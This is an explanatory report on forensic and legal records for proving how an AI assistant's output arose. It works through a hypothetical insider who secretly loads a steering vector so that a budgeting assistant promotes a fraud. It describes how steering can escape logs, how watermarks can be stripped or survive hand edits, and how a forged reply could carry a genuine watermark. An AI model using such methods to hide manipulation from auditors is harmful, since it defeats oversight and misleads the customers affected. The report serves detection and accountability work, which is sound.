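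Under C2PA, a checker can recover a lost manifest if the signer stored a copy in a searchable database. The checker finds the copy using either a watermark or a fingerprint of the content. For the savings reply, even a search for the exact wording might be enough, but investigators would want someone other than the firm to hold the database.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A text watermark is a small bias in the choice of tokens, which a detector with the right key can find later. In the method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which Camargo summarises, the serving software divides the vocabulary into preferred and non-preferred tokens before each choice, then makes the preferred tokens somewhat more likely. The division looks random to anyone without the key.

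Take the earlier example in which the unaltered model gives "savings" a probability of 0.7 and "guaranteed" 0.3. If only "guaranteed" is preferred and the watermark doubles its weight, its probability becomes

$$\frac{2 \times 0.3}{0.7 + 2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.46$$

If the watermark favours only "savings", the probability of "guaranteed" falls to about 0.18. Across many positions these effects largely cancel out, so the watermark does not consistently favour either word.

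The detector uses the key to recreate the divisions and counts the preferred tokens. If half the vocabulary is preferred each time, ordinary text of $T$ tokens should contain about $T/2$ of them. With $g$ preferred tokens in the text, the usual score is

$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

For a 200-token reply with 130 preferred tokens, $z$ is about 4.2. A count that high would occur by chance in fewer than one text in 50,000.

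Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Camargo cites as a step towards large-scale use, draws several candidate tokens and chooses one through a knockout contest. The watermarking key and the preceding text determine the candidates' scores, and the detector checks whether the chosen tokens score higher than chance would predict.

A match is strong evidence that software with the firm's key generated most of the text, but it does not identify the user. The firm could give each customer a different key, but testing one reply against many keys would increase the risk of a false match. If each wrong key had a one-in-50,000 chance of matching, trying 10,000 of them would produce at least one false match about 18% of the time.

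In the savings case, a watermark would help most if someone had written a new reply and put it in the log, because that text would probably lack the pattern. It would help much less if someone had only inserted the scheme's web address. Replacing 15 of the 200 tokens by hand would reduce the expected number of preferred tokens from 130 to about 128, so the reply would still pass the watermark test. Fifteen tokens are also too few to test separately, especially in a web address, where the first few characters largely determine the rest. An insider could also have the firm's own system generate a false reply, which would carry a genuine watermark.

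Steering would probably leave the watermark in place. The watermark acts on the output probabilities, after the model has computed its activations, so it would bias word choices in the same way whether or not the model was steered. Strong steering could weaken the pattern if it made the reply repetitive and left fewer plausible word choices. This is an inference from how the two methods work, not a measured result. Researchers could test it by generating replies with the same key at several steering strengths and comparing the detection rates. If the watermark survives, finding it would not help an investigator decide whether someone had steered the model.

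A watermark is itself an output-probability rule, though a harmless one, so the firm would have to log it for a re-run to work.

Operators of open-weight models usually add watermarks in the serving software, so the firm could leave them out and an intruder with enough access could turn them off. *Media Integrity and Authentication* notes that watermarks survive more changes to a file than C2PA metadata does, but recommends them only for information that is not critical to security. It also warns that copying a watermark from one piece of media to another is difficult but possible.

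### Marking duties in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to make sure the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". It also requires that chatbot users be told they are interacting with AI, and that organisations label deepfakes and certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest. On 10 June 2026 the EU published a final code of practice on how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026).

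In January 2026, Constable and Hadley reported that Microsoft, at least, would argue for excluding plain text from enforcement of Article 50, even though that provision expressly mentions text.

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires more detailed hidden marks, which must include, as far as is technically feasible, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. An October 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, it also bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping certain provenance data. The marking requirement covers images, video and audio from systems with more than a million monthly users, but not text.

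If the budgeting firm offered its assistant in the EU, Article 50 could require it to mark the savings reply as AI-generated. Nobody disputes that an AI system wrote the reply, so a mark that gave no other details would hardly help the investigation. California's list would be more useful because it includes the system's version, the time and a unique identifier, but it does not cover text such as the savings reply. Even for an image, the list does not include the steering settings.

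## Making the records stand up in court

Before relying on a record, a court considers whether it is genuine, whether the process that made it is reliable and who has handled it since. Even a record that passes these tests may not prove the point in dispute. The US Federal Rules of Evidence set out the tests in some detail, so suppose the budgeting firm is American and federal prosecutors charge Tom, the engineer who loaded the steering vector, with fraud. The prosecutors want to use the prompt and output log, a re-run of the customer's conversation and an activation fingerprint as evidence.

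### What the US rules require

| Rule | What the party offering the record has to provide |
|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | Evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result |
| 902(13) | A qualified person's certificate that such a process generated the record |
| 902(14) | A qualified person's certificate that a copy matches the original data, usually because the hashes match |
| 803(6), the business-records exception | Proof that the business made the record at or near the time, as a regular practice, from someone with knowledge |
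| 702 | Proof that an expert used enough data and a reliable method, and applied the method reliably |

Rules 901 and 902 concern authenticity, and the standard is low. Prosecutors need only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is the firm's. Rule 702 sets a higher standard, under which they must persuade the judge that the expert's method is more likely than not reliable. Authenticating the log doesn't establish that. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, notes that the other side can still challenge a record's reliability after someone has certified it under Rule 902(13).

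Prosecutors can use a certificate instead of a live witness to authenticate records, but a court may reject a vague one. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, describes a New York case in which the government offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages. The judge refused to admit them all in advance because the certificate did not establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. A court in Mississippi rejected certificates for a delivery truck's movement data because they did not address the system's accuracy. The budgeting firm's certificate should therefore explain how the server writes a log entry and how the firm knows the entries are accurate.

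Judges applying Rule 702 still use the factors the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. The list is a guide, so a method can pass without satisfying every factor.

The business-records exception is to the hearsay rule, which generally bars using out-of-court statements to prove what they assert. Courts have mostly held that output a machine produces by itself is not hearsay, because the rule covers only statements by people.

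### The prompt and output log in evidence

Hearsay would be a smaller obstacle to admitting the log than it looks. Prosecutors would offer the assistant's reply to prove that the assistant recommended the scheme, not that the scheme pays 2% a month, so the reply wouldn't be hearsay. The customer's question wouldn't be hearsay either, unless prosecutors needed it to prove that she had £5,000. The server adds the time and account number automatically.

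Notes by the firm's staff are different. If Priya recorded her approval of a vector when she gave it, as the firm's engineers always did, the business-records exception should cover her note. But the court could exclude as untrustworthy any explanation of the vector that Tom wrote after the customer complained, since he had a reason to protect himself.

Few courts would demand a published error rate for ordinary logging software, but the firm could measure one by sending test requests and comparing each with its log entry. The qualified witness would need to understand how the firm creates and stores the log, but need not have built it. Tom's lawyer would ask that witness whether someone could change the model's activations without creating an entry. On the budgeting firm's system, the answer is yes. The log would still be admissible as a record of the conversation, but the prosecutors would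 need other evidence to prove steering.

### A re-run score in evidence

A re-run score is an expert's inference, so it must satisfy Rule 702. The expert might testify that the trusted model would almost never have chosen the first token of the scheme's address, and conclude that the log omits something that shaped the reply.

The method's weak point is its testing, because Karvonen and colleagues did not measure error rates for steering or for single replies. A judge could reasonably exclude a claim that the method detects steering in a single 200-token reply with 99% accuracy. An expert could more easily defend the narrower opinion that these words were very improbable under the published weights and the declared settings.

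A validation study could fill much of this gap. Researchers would generate thousands of answers to savings questions, some with steering at various strengths and some without, and give them to an analyst who did not know which were which. They would also have to vary the hardware and serving software. If the analyst wrongly flagged none of $n$ independent unsteered replies, the highest false-alarm rate $p$ compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

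$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 unsteered replies and none falsely flagged, the expert could say that the false-alarm rate was probably below about one in 1,000. With 30, the expert could say only that it was probably below about one in ten. The expert should also fix the threshold before scoring the disputed reply. Otherwise Tom's lawyer could argue that the expert chose one that would incriminate Tom.

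The witness needs to understand sampling and rounding, so a technician who only ran the script would not be enough. In a criminal trial, the defendant also has a right to confront the analyst who made a forensic report, so the Supreme Court limited another expert's use of such a report in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may rely on another analyst's report at all, and most apparently say no. If someone else loaded the weights and recorded the settings, prosecutors would be wise to call that person too.

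### An activation fingerprint in evidence

To use a fingerprint as evidence, someone from the firm has to explain how the server recorded it during the conversation, and an expert has to explain the comparison with the re-run. A certificate under Rule 902(13) could cover the recording. An outsider who holds a commitment to the fingerprint from that day could testify that nobody has replaced it since.

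The expert would again have no published error rate for steering. If the firm used TOPLOC, Tom's lawyer would also raise Karvonen and colleagues' criticism of its fixed threshold. The prosecutors' best answer would be a blind study that tests the vector from Tom's server and several unrelated vectors on the same model and type of machine.

That study would also limit how strongly the expert could state the conclusion. If a re-run with Tom's vector matches the fingerprint and a re-run without it does not, the result is strong evidence that this vector was active. But different vectors can have the same effect, so the expert should describe the fingerprint as consistent with Tom's vector and report how many of the alternatives also matched.

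How much weight the fingerprint carries could depend on who testifies about the recording. If Tom maintained the fingerprinting software, he could have altered it along with the model. The prosecutors would need another engineer, or a hardware attestation and someone who can explain it, to show that the published recording code was running.

### Reform of the US rules

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a draft Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would have applied Rule 702's reliability tests to machine-generated evidence that a party offered without an expert. Proskauer, a law firm, cites the committee's example of a party using an AI diagnostic report to prove that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The American Association for Justice argued that the draft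 could apply to routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union said that parties were already presenting such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machines, ordinarily requires an expert, and requires the party to give notice. But the committee chose not to publish it, and the Standing Committee above it took no action in June. Proskauer describes that inaction as sending the rule back for revision.

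The committee planned to consult technical experts in the autumn, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes an October symposium on whether the drafts were needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, Rule 707 can't take effect before December 2029 even if the committee revives it.

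Rule 707 would make little difference to the log, since the assistant's recommendation is the event in dispute, not an expert opinion about it. The rule could apply to a re-run score that prosecutors presented through a technician. Even as informal guidance, the draft's explanatory note would be useful, because it suggests that judges consider which records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Under the note, validation studies showing a low error rate can also make up for a process nobody can explain.

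A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee has not approved this draft either, partly because few judges have faced the problem. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

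Others disagree about what should replace it, or whether anything should. NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025) describes a rival rule proposed by Paul Grimm, a retired judge, and Maura Grossman, a law professor. If a jury could reasonably find that an item was fabricated, the court would admit it only if its value as proof outweighed the prejudice to the other side. Delfino (2025), a law professor who has proposed another version of Rule 901(c), warns that witness testimony and metadata checks may miss AI manipulation. By contrast, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford argues in a talk summarised by Starling Lab (2026) that courts already have the tools they need.

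None of these deepfake rules would cover steering. If Tom steered the assistant, the log is an authentic record of a reply the assistant actually gave. Rule 901(c) wouldn't even cover a false log entry that Tom typed by hand, because generative AI would not have written it.

The law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants to abolish Rule 901(b)(9). He argues that the rule concerns whether a process works, which is a question of reliability, but sits among rules with the lower standard for authenticity. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, agreed that the rule was "problematic" but worried about losing a way to authenticate simple devices such as electric scales. The Texas essay tested this worry on 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. Nearly all involved more complex electronics, such as phones and computers, and the party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only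 two. In 13, the court mentioned or discussed a witness with knowledge as another way to authenticate the evidence. Written opinions are a small sample of what happens in courtrooms, but abolishing the rule would probably not stop an engineer from authenticating the firm's log.

Jeffrey Bellin proposes treating statements by AI as hearsay (abstract reproduced in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). The abstract gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had concluded that the defendant was guilty, which no current rule squarely prevents. The savings reply would probably remain admissible under Bellin's proposal, because prosecutors would not be offering it as true. But suppose the firm had used one of the models that researchers have trained to report steering, and it reported that someone had injected a concept. Prosecutors would be offering that report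 as true, so they would need a hearsay exception.

### Chain of custody

Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. ISO/IEC 27037 (2012), an international standard on collecting and preserving digital evidence, recommends recording a unique identifier for each item, who accessed it, when and where, who checked it out and why, and any unavoidable change to it and who was responsible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice in its *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006).

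NIST also advises investigators to consider volatile data, which disappears when a machine loses power. That matters for steering because a vector may exist only in the server's memory. A firm that receives a complaint might restart its assistant as a precaution and erase the best evidence of what went wrong. If the vector may still be loaded, the investigator should copy the memory first, then the vector files, logs, settings and weights. The investigator should then hash each item and work only on copies.

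In the savings case Tom had already removed the vector, so the investigators would be looking for the file on disk. Their custody record might begin like this:

| Time | Person | Action | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May, 09:10 | Investigator | Copies the server's memory and disk | Recorded |
| 20 May, 11:30 | Evidence clerk | Receives the sealed drive | Matches |
| 2 June, 14:00 | Analyst | Makes a working copy for the re-run | Matches |
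| 2 June, 16:20 | Analyst | Compresses the weights to fit the test machine | New hash, reason recorded |

The compression noted in the last entry would spoil the re-run, because compressed weights give different scores. Without the custody record, the defence might not learn that the analyst had caused the difference. The record also lets another expert return to the original copy and repeat the test on a larger machine.

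ISO/IEC 27037 calls a result repeatable if the same method and equipment produce it again, and reproducible if the same method produces it on different equipment. Different types of GPU round numbers differently, so an expert who re-runs a logged conversation on another type has to state in advance how much the output can differ and still count as the same result.

The custody record does not cover the weeks before the investigators arrived, when the firm had the only copies. A hash-chained log could help fill that gap. If the model is closed, the investigators may never get its weights. They would have to ask the developer to preserve the version that produced the reply before an update replaced it, and to let an independent expert run that version on the developer's own systems.

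US courts usually admit evidence despite a gap in custody and let the jury weigh the gap. In civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge act when a party loses electronic information that it should have preserved for the lawsuit. The rule does not require anyone to create records, so a judge could use it against a firm that deleted its activation fingerprints after the complaint, but not against one that never made any.

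### Hidden changes in the Post Office's Horizon system

British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in Post Office branches, using evidence from an accounting system called Horizon. Fujitsu supplied the system, which came into use in 1999. When Horizon showed shortfalls in branch accounts, the Post Office treated them as missing money that the branch managers, known as subpostmasters, had to repay. Many of the prosecutions were for theft or false accounting.

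The Post Office denied for years that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely. In the civil case *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit and delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, a transaction they inserted could look as if it had come from the branch. Remote access undermined the assumption that someone in the branch had made every change to its accounts. Bugs could also produce false shortfalls.

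Subpostmasters could not find such a change in the reports on their own terminals. Fuller audit data existed, but Fujitsu held it and the Post Office decided whether to request it. Until July 2015, even Fujitsu's records showed only when staff with the most powerful access had signed on and off, not what they had done in between. The budgeting firm's log has a similar gap, because it would not record a vector that Tom loaded while he was signed on.

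The law made the gap more damaging. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. Parliament removed the requirement after the Law Commission recommended repeal, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters therefore had to find evidence of faults in a system they could not inspect.

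Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Her expert could suggest how Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, might have caused the shortfall at her branch, but had too little data to show that it had. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction and 38 others in 2021. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof. In 2024 Parliament cancelled most of the remaining convictions by statute.

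A qualified witness didn't solve the problem either. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that its main technical expert, a Fujitsu engineer, had not told courts about bugs he knew of. If an engineer from the budgeting firm is the only person who can explain its records, the defence should have its own expert with access to the same data.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption that computers work correctly, as it applies to criminal cases in England and Wales. The ministry proposed exempting routine material, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, from any change. The call closed that April with the presumption still in place.

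Replacing it with the old requirement would not be enough for AI records, because a steered assistant can be working correctly, in the sense that the server is running as configured. Prosecutors would need to show which configuration was running and that the computer had no fault. A witness at a January 2026 hearing on Rule 707 raised much the same concern about the simple instruments that the first draft exempted. In testimony published by U.S. Courts, the witness asked how anyone would ensure that such a device had not been "altered or upgraded".

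### When a possibility of tampering is enough

Almost any digital record could be false, and courts could hardly function if saying so were enough to have one rejected. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* describes defence lawyers starting to use a "deepfake defense" against genuine evidence. Someone who had plainly asked a chatbot for illegal images could likewise claim that an unknown engineer had steered the model into producing them.

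Judges have generally been unsympathetic to claims that evidence might be fake. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. Mitchell, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, recounts how Tesla would not confirm that a video of Elon Musk was authentic, arguing that his fame made him a target for deepfakes. The judge criticised the company for relying on a mere possibility. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports similar guidance for judges in Canada, which cites an Ontario court's rejection of unsupported claims that police had manipulated body-camera footage.

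That approach is right when the person making the claim could have supported it. Tesla was well placed to find out whether its own chief executive had made the recorded statements. Misra could not examine Fujitsu's servers, and a customer of the budgeting assistant can't examine its activations. If a court demands evidence of steering before it orders the firm to hand over its records, the customer may never be able to provide it.

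A fair rule would require less evidence to get access to the records than to reject them. A party seeking access might only need to show that the server had steering software installed, that the configuration record had a gap around the time of the reply, or that the reply contained something that nothing in the prompt explains. If the firm then produced a complete configuration record and a fingerprint that matched an unsteered re-run, the court could reasonably dismiss the claim of steering unless the other side found a specific flaw. If the firm had kept no such records, the court could give its log less weight as evidence about steering and still accept it as proof of what the assistant wrote.

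### How the standard of proof changes the result

If the records cannot rule out that someone altered the model, a prosecution may fail where a civil claim could still succeed. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which English judges usually explain by telling juries they must be sure. Most civil claims need only be more likely true than not. Regulators often use the civil standard too, although this depends on the country and the penalty.

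Suppose a careful observer heard all the evidence in the savings case and then gave these probabilities. They are illustrative, and courts do not ask juries for percentages.

| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tom loaded the vector to promote the scheme | 60% |
| Tom loaded it without knowing what it would do | 15% |
| Someone else used Tom's login to load it | 15% |
| Something other than steering caused the reply | 10% |

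If the firm sued Tom for deliberately promoting the fraud, a 60% probability that he did it would be enough to win. Prosecutors would have to prove the same thing, but a 40% chance of some other explanation is far too much doubt for a conviction. Even if a fingerprint gave better evidence about steering and ruled out the last explanation, the probability that Tom did it would rise only to about 67%, because the fingerprint can't show who was using the login or what that person intended. Prosecutors would do better to look for messages between Tom and the fraudsters, payments to him, or proof that he was at the keyboard.

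The customer's claim against the firm might not depend on which of the four explanations is correct. If the law makes the firm liable for what its assistant recommends, she has to prove that the assistant made the recommendation and that she lost money because of it. Negligence would be harder to prove, because the firm might not be at fault for an unpredictable model error, though it probably would be for an unapproved vector on its server.

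A regulator could have an even easier task if its rules require a firm to control changes to its assistant. An unapproved vector would then be a breach whether Tom or an intruder added it, or someone added it by mistake. Those explanations add up to 90% in the table, so the regulator could act under the civil standard without deciding who was responsible.

For an accused user, the possibility that the model was steered matters most when the prompt is ambiguous and the prosecution infers the user's intent from the reply, because steering could explain the words that look incriminating. In such a case, if steering is a realistic possibility and the prosecution does not rebut it, it could amount to reasonable doubt, even if the log is perfectly accurate.

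## Choosing which records to require

A court can weigh only the records that exist, and the budgeting firm kept very few. Current law would probably not have required it to keep more. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs only for certain systems, starting in December 2027. California's law on advanced AI applies to the companies that train the largest models, and a White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Neither the EU nor the California law mentions activations or steering, though some of the wording is broad enough to cover a change inside a running model.

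### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's logging rules cover "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that EU safety law already regulates. Others are used in fields listed in Annex III, including employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Judging creditworthiness is on the list, but suggesting where to keep £5,000 doesn't seem to be, so the budgeting assistant is probably exempt. The rules would cover it if the firm also used it to screen loan applicants.

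The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers blame late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

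Some systems may be exempt from the logging duty for longer. Under Article 111(2), a system on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private firm that launched a high-risk assistant in November 2027 could therefore put off logging, and it is unclear whether loading a steering vector would count as a significant design change.

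Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original compliance assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). Because the definition refers to the system rather than its weights, an unplanned vector that made an assistant much less accurate could qualify, but a vector the provider had planned from the start would not, even if it strongly shaped the replies.

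The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The institute suggests, among other things, identifying inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and giving each dataset a unique identifier. A firm could do both and still have no record of a vector. The Act is more precise about remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, but its list of required records leaves out the state of the model. These systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

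Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months (law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26*). The budgeting firm would count as a provider because it sells the assistant under its own name, even though another company trained the model. Both articles cover only logs that the system generates and the organisation controls, so neither requires anyone to start recording activations. Six months is also too short for a customer who was told to leave her savings alone for two years.

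The duty to report serious incidents covers steering more easily because it depends on the harm, not on which component caused it. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*, a compliance guide, gives shorter limits of ten days after a death and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* notes that even an indirect causal link is enough under the Commission's draft guidance. One customer's loss of £5,000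 would probably not count as a serious incident, but hundreds of similar losses might.

Article 73 could also preserve evidence of steering. While investigating an incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Removing a vector would be such an alteration. This rule would not have stopped Tom, who removed his vector the same morning, long before anybody complained.

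Article 5 of the Act, which applies to systems of every risk level, bans certain manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm. Camargo cautions that undisclosed steering doesn't automatically break this rule, since much depends on its purpose and consequences. Steering an assistant to promote a fraud is more likely to break it than steering one to slightly prefer a brand. But the ban doesn't require anyone to keep records, so a regulator would have to prove a violation with whatever records the firm happened to have.

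### California's SB 53 and the White House accord

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

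One kind of incident reportable under SB 53 is unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury. Steering doesn't change the weights, so if an authorised engineer at a developer steered a model and someone died as a result, this wording might not cover it. It could cover the same vector if it were saved into the weight file, even though the effect would be the same. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, whatever the mechanism, but the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 does not require prompt logs or configuration records, and it doesn't apply to a firm that only runs someone else's model.

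Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord adds no legal requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding.

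Monitoring alignment during deployment could include watching for unapproved steering, but the published commitments do not specify which records to keep. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, with no deadline for the auditors to finish, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Those standards would be a natural place to require a record of every change to a running model.

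The companies also choose and pay the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. An auditor who saw only the documents the client had selected would be no better placed than an investigator with the budgeting firm's log.

### A record set in three levels

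A regulator that wanted to close these gaps could require records at three levels. The least demanding is a full log, which contains the prompts, the outputs and everything else the model read. The second is a tamper-evident configuration record, linked to each reply along with the reply's sampling seed. The most demanding is an outside check, in which someone independent of the firm compares activation fingerprints or hardware attestation with the other records.

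| | Full log | Configuration record and seed | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Whole conversation, hidden instruction, retrieved passages, request settings | Weights, vectors, rules and settings in use, who changed and approved them, and the seed | Fingerprints of the activations, or a signed hardware statement |
| Who keeps it | The operator | The operator, with hashes held by an outsider | The operator, with commitments held by an outsider |
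| Who can read it | Security staff, the customer for her own conversations, investigators with legal authority | Engineers and auditors; the outsider sees only hashes | An auditor with access to the weights |
| Main cost | Protecting private text | Staff time for approvals | Expert time, computing power for re-runs, and slower service if the firm uses protected hardware |

Storage would be a minor expense. Suppose the budgeting firm handles 10,000 conversations a month, averaging 1,500 tokens each, including the hidden instruction and retrieved passages. English text takes about four bytes per token, so the full log would grow by about 60 megabytes a month. Fingerprints at eight bytes per token would add 120 megabytes. The seed and a configuration identifier might take 64 bytes per conversation, which adds less than one megabyte.

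The software should log the full text at the last point before it enters the model. If the software logged it earlier, another program could then insert a passage that the log would not include. To save space, the firm can store each version of its hidden instruction once and refer to it by its hash.

For the configuration record, Camargo proposes a signed statement that ties the parts of the serving system together:

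$$R = \text{Sign}_K\big(H(\theta),\, H(I),\, H(S),\, H(C),\, t\big)$$

$H$ is a hash function, $K$ is the signing key and $t$ is the time. The hashes cover the weights $\theta$, the steering and output-probability rules $I$, the sampling settings $S$ and the serving code $C$. As written, the statement applies to a server at one moment, so the operator should add the hash of the log entry to tie the statement to a conversation. The operator should also add hashes of the hidden instruction and the retrieval set-up, as in Camargo's deployment manifest.

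The outside check requires someone who can run the model. A university laboratory or a specialist company could do it if the weights are open. With a closed model, the auditor would probably have to work on the developer's machines and confirm that the weights there were the ones used to serve customers. Camargo adds that a valid attestation shows only that the declared rules were running, so someone still has to decide whether those rules were acceptable.

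### The savings case at each level

Suppose the budgeting firm had kept all three, and that the scheme's website was already online when the developer collected its training text, so that none of the six explanations is out of the question from the start. Suppose also that the records contain the following:

- The full log has the customer's whole session, the hidden instruction and two retrieved web pages. None of them mentions the scheme.
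- The configuration record lists the developer's published weights and no steering vector. An outsider has held its hash since that afternoon. When an investigator re-runs the conversation with the logged seed, the trusted model names an ordinary savings account, and the logged name of the scheme scores far below it.
- An outside auditor finds that the saved fingerprint doesn't match the re-run, but does match when the auditor adds a vector from Tom's disk. A hardware statement that covers the weight file confirms that it was the published one.

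| Explanation | Full log | Configuration record and seed | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | Rules out | Already ruled out | Already ruled out |
| A hidden instruction or retrieved document | Weakens | Leaves standing | Weakens further |
| Steering or an output-probability rule | Leaves standing | Leaves standing | Leaves steering standing, weakens a probability rule |
| Altered weights | Leaves standing | Weakens | Rules out |
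| An ordinary model error | Leaves standing | Rules out | Already ruled out |
| A false log | Leaves standing | Weakens | Weakens further |

The first five rows assume that the log is genuine. The full log weakens the second explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the firm's own software recorded the input and could have missed a passage. A missing passage could also explain why the seeded re-run differs. The outside check makes a missing passage much less likely, because the logged text and Tom's vector together account for the fingerprint, and any unlogged passage would have had to leave the activations almost unchanged.

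The configuration record lists no steering vector, but that doesn't rule out steering, because Tom could have loaded a vector without creating an entry. The failed re-run shows that something affected the reply. A probability rule could explain the reply's wording but not the fingerprint, because such a rule acts after the final layer.

The outsider's copy of the hash rules out any rewriting of the log after that afternoon, but someone who controlled the server during the conversation could still have recorded a false reply and a matching hash. The customer's own saved copy would be better evidence of the actual reply than anything the firm holds.

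If the trusted model had recommended the scheme in the same words during the re-run, the leading explanation in the table would be an ordinary error.

An investigator will often have less than this. Suppose the firm kept the full log and a fingerprint but no seed, and nobody has found a vector. All the numbers that follow are invented. Before the comparison, the investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that someone steered the model, which is odds of 1 to 19. The fingerprint would fail to match in 90% of steered conversations and in 2% of unsteered ones, where the cause would be a missing passage or a difference in hardware. If the fingerprint fails to match, the new odds are

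$$\frac{1}{19} \times \frac{0.90}{0.02} = \frac{45}{19} \approx 2.4$$

or a probability of about 70%. If it matches, the probability of steering falls to about 0.5%.

The result depends heavily on how often unsteered conversations fail the test. If 10% failed instead of 2%, a mismatch would raise the probability of steering to only 32%. Nobody has measured that rate for steering, so regulators should fund the measurement before they require fingerprints.

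### Privacy and zero-retention contracts

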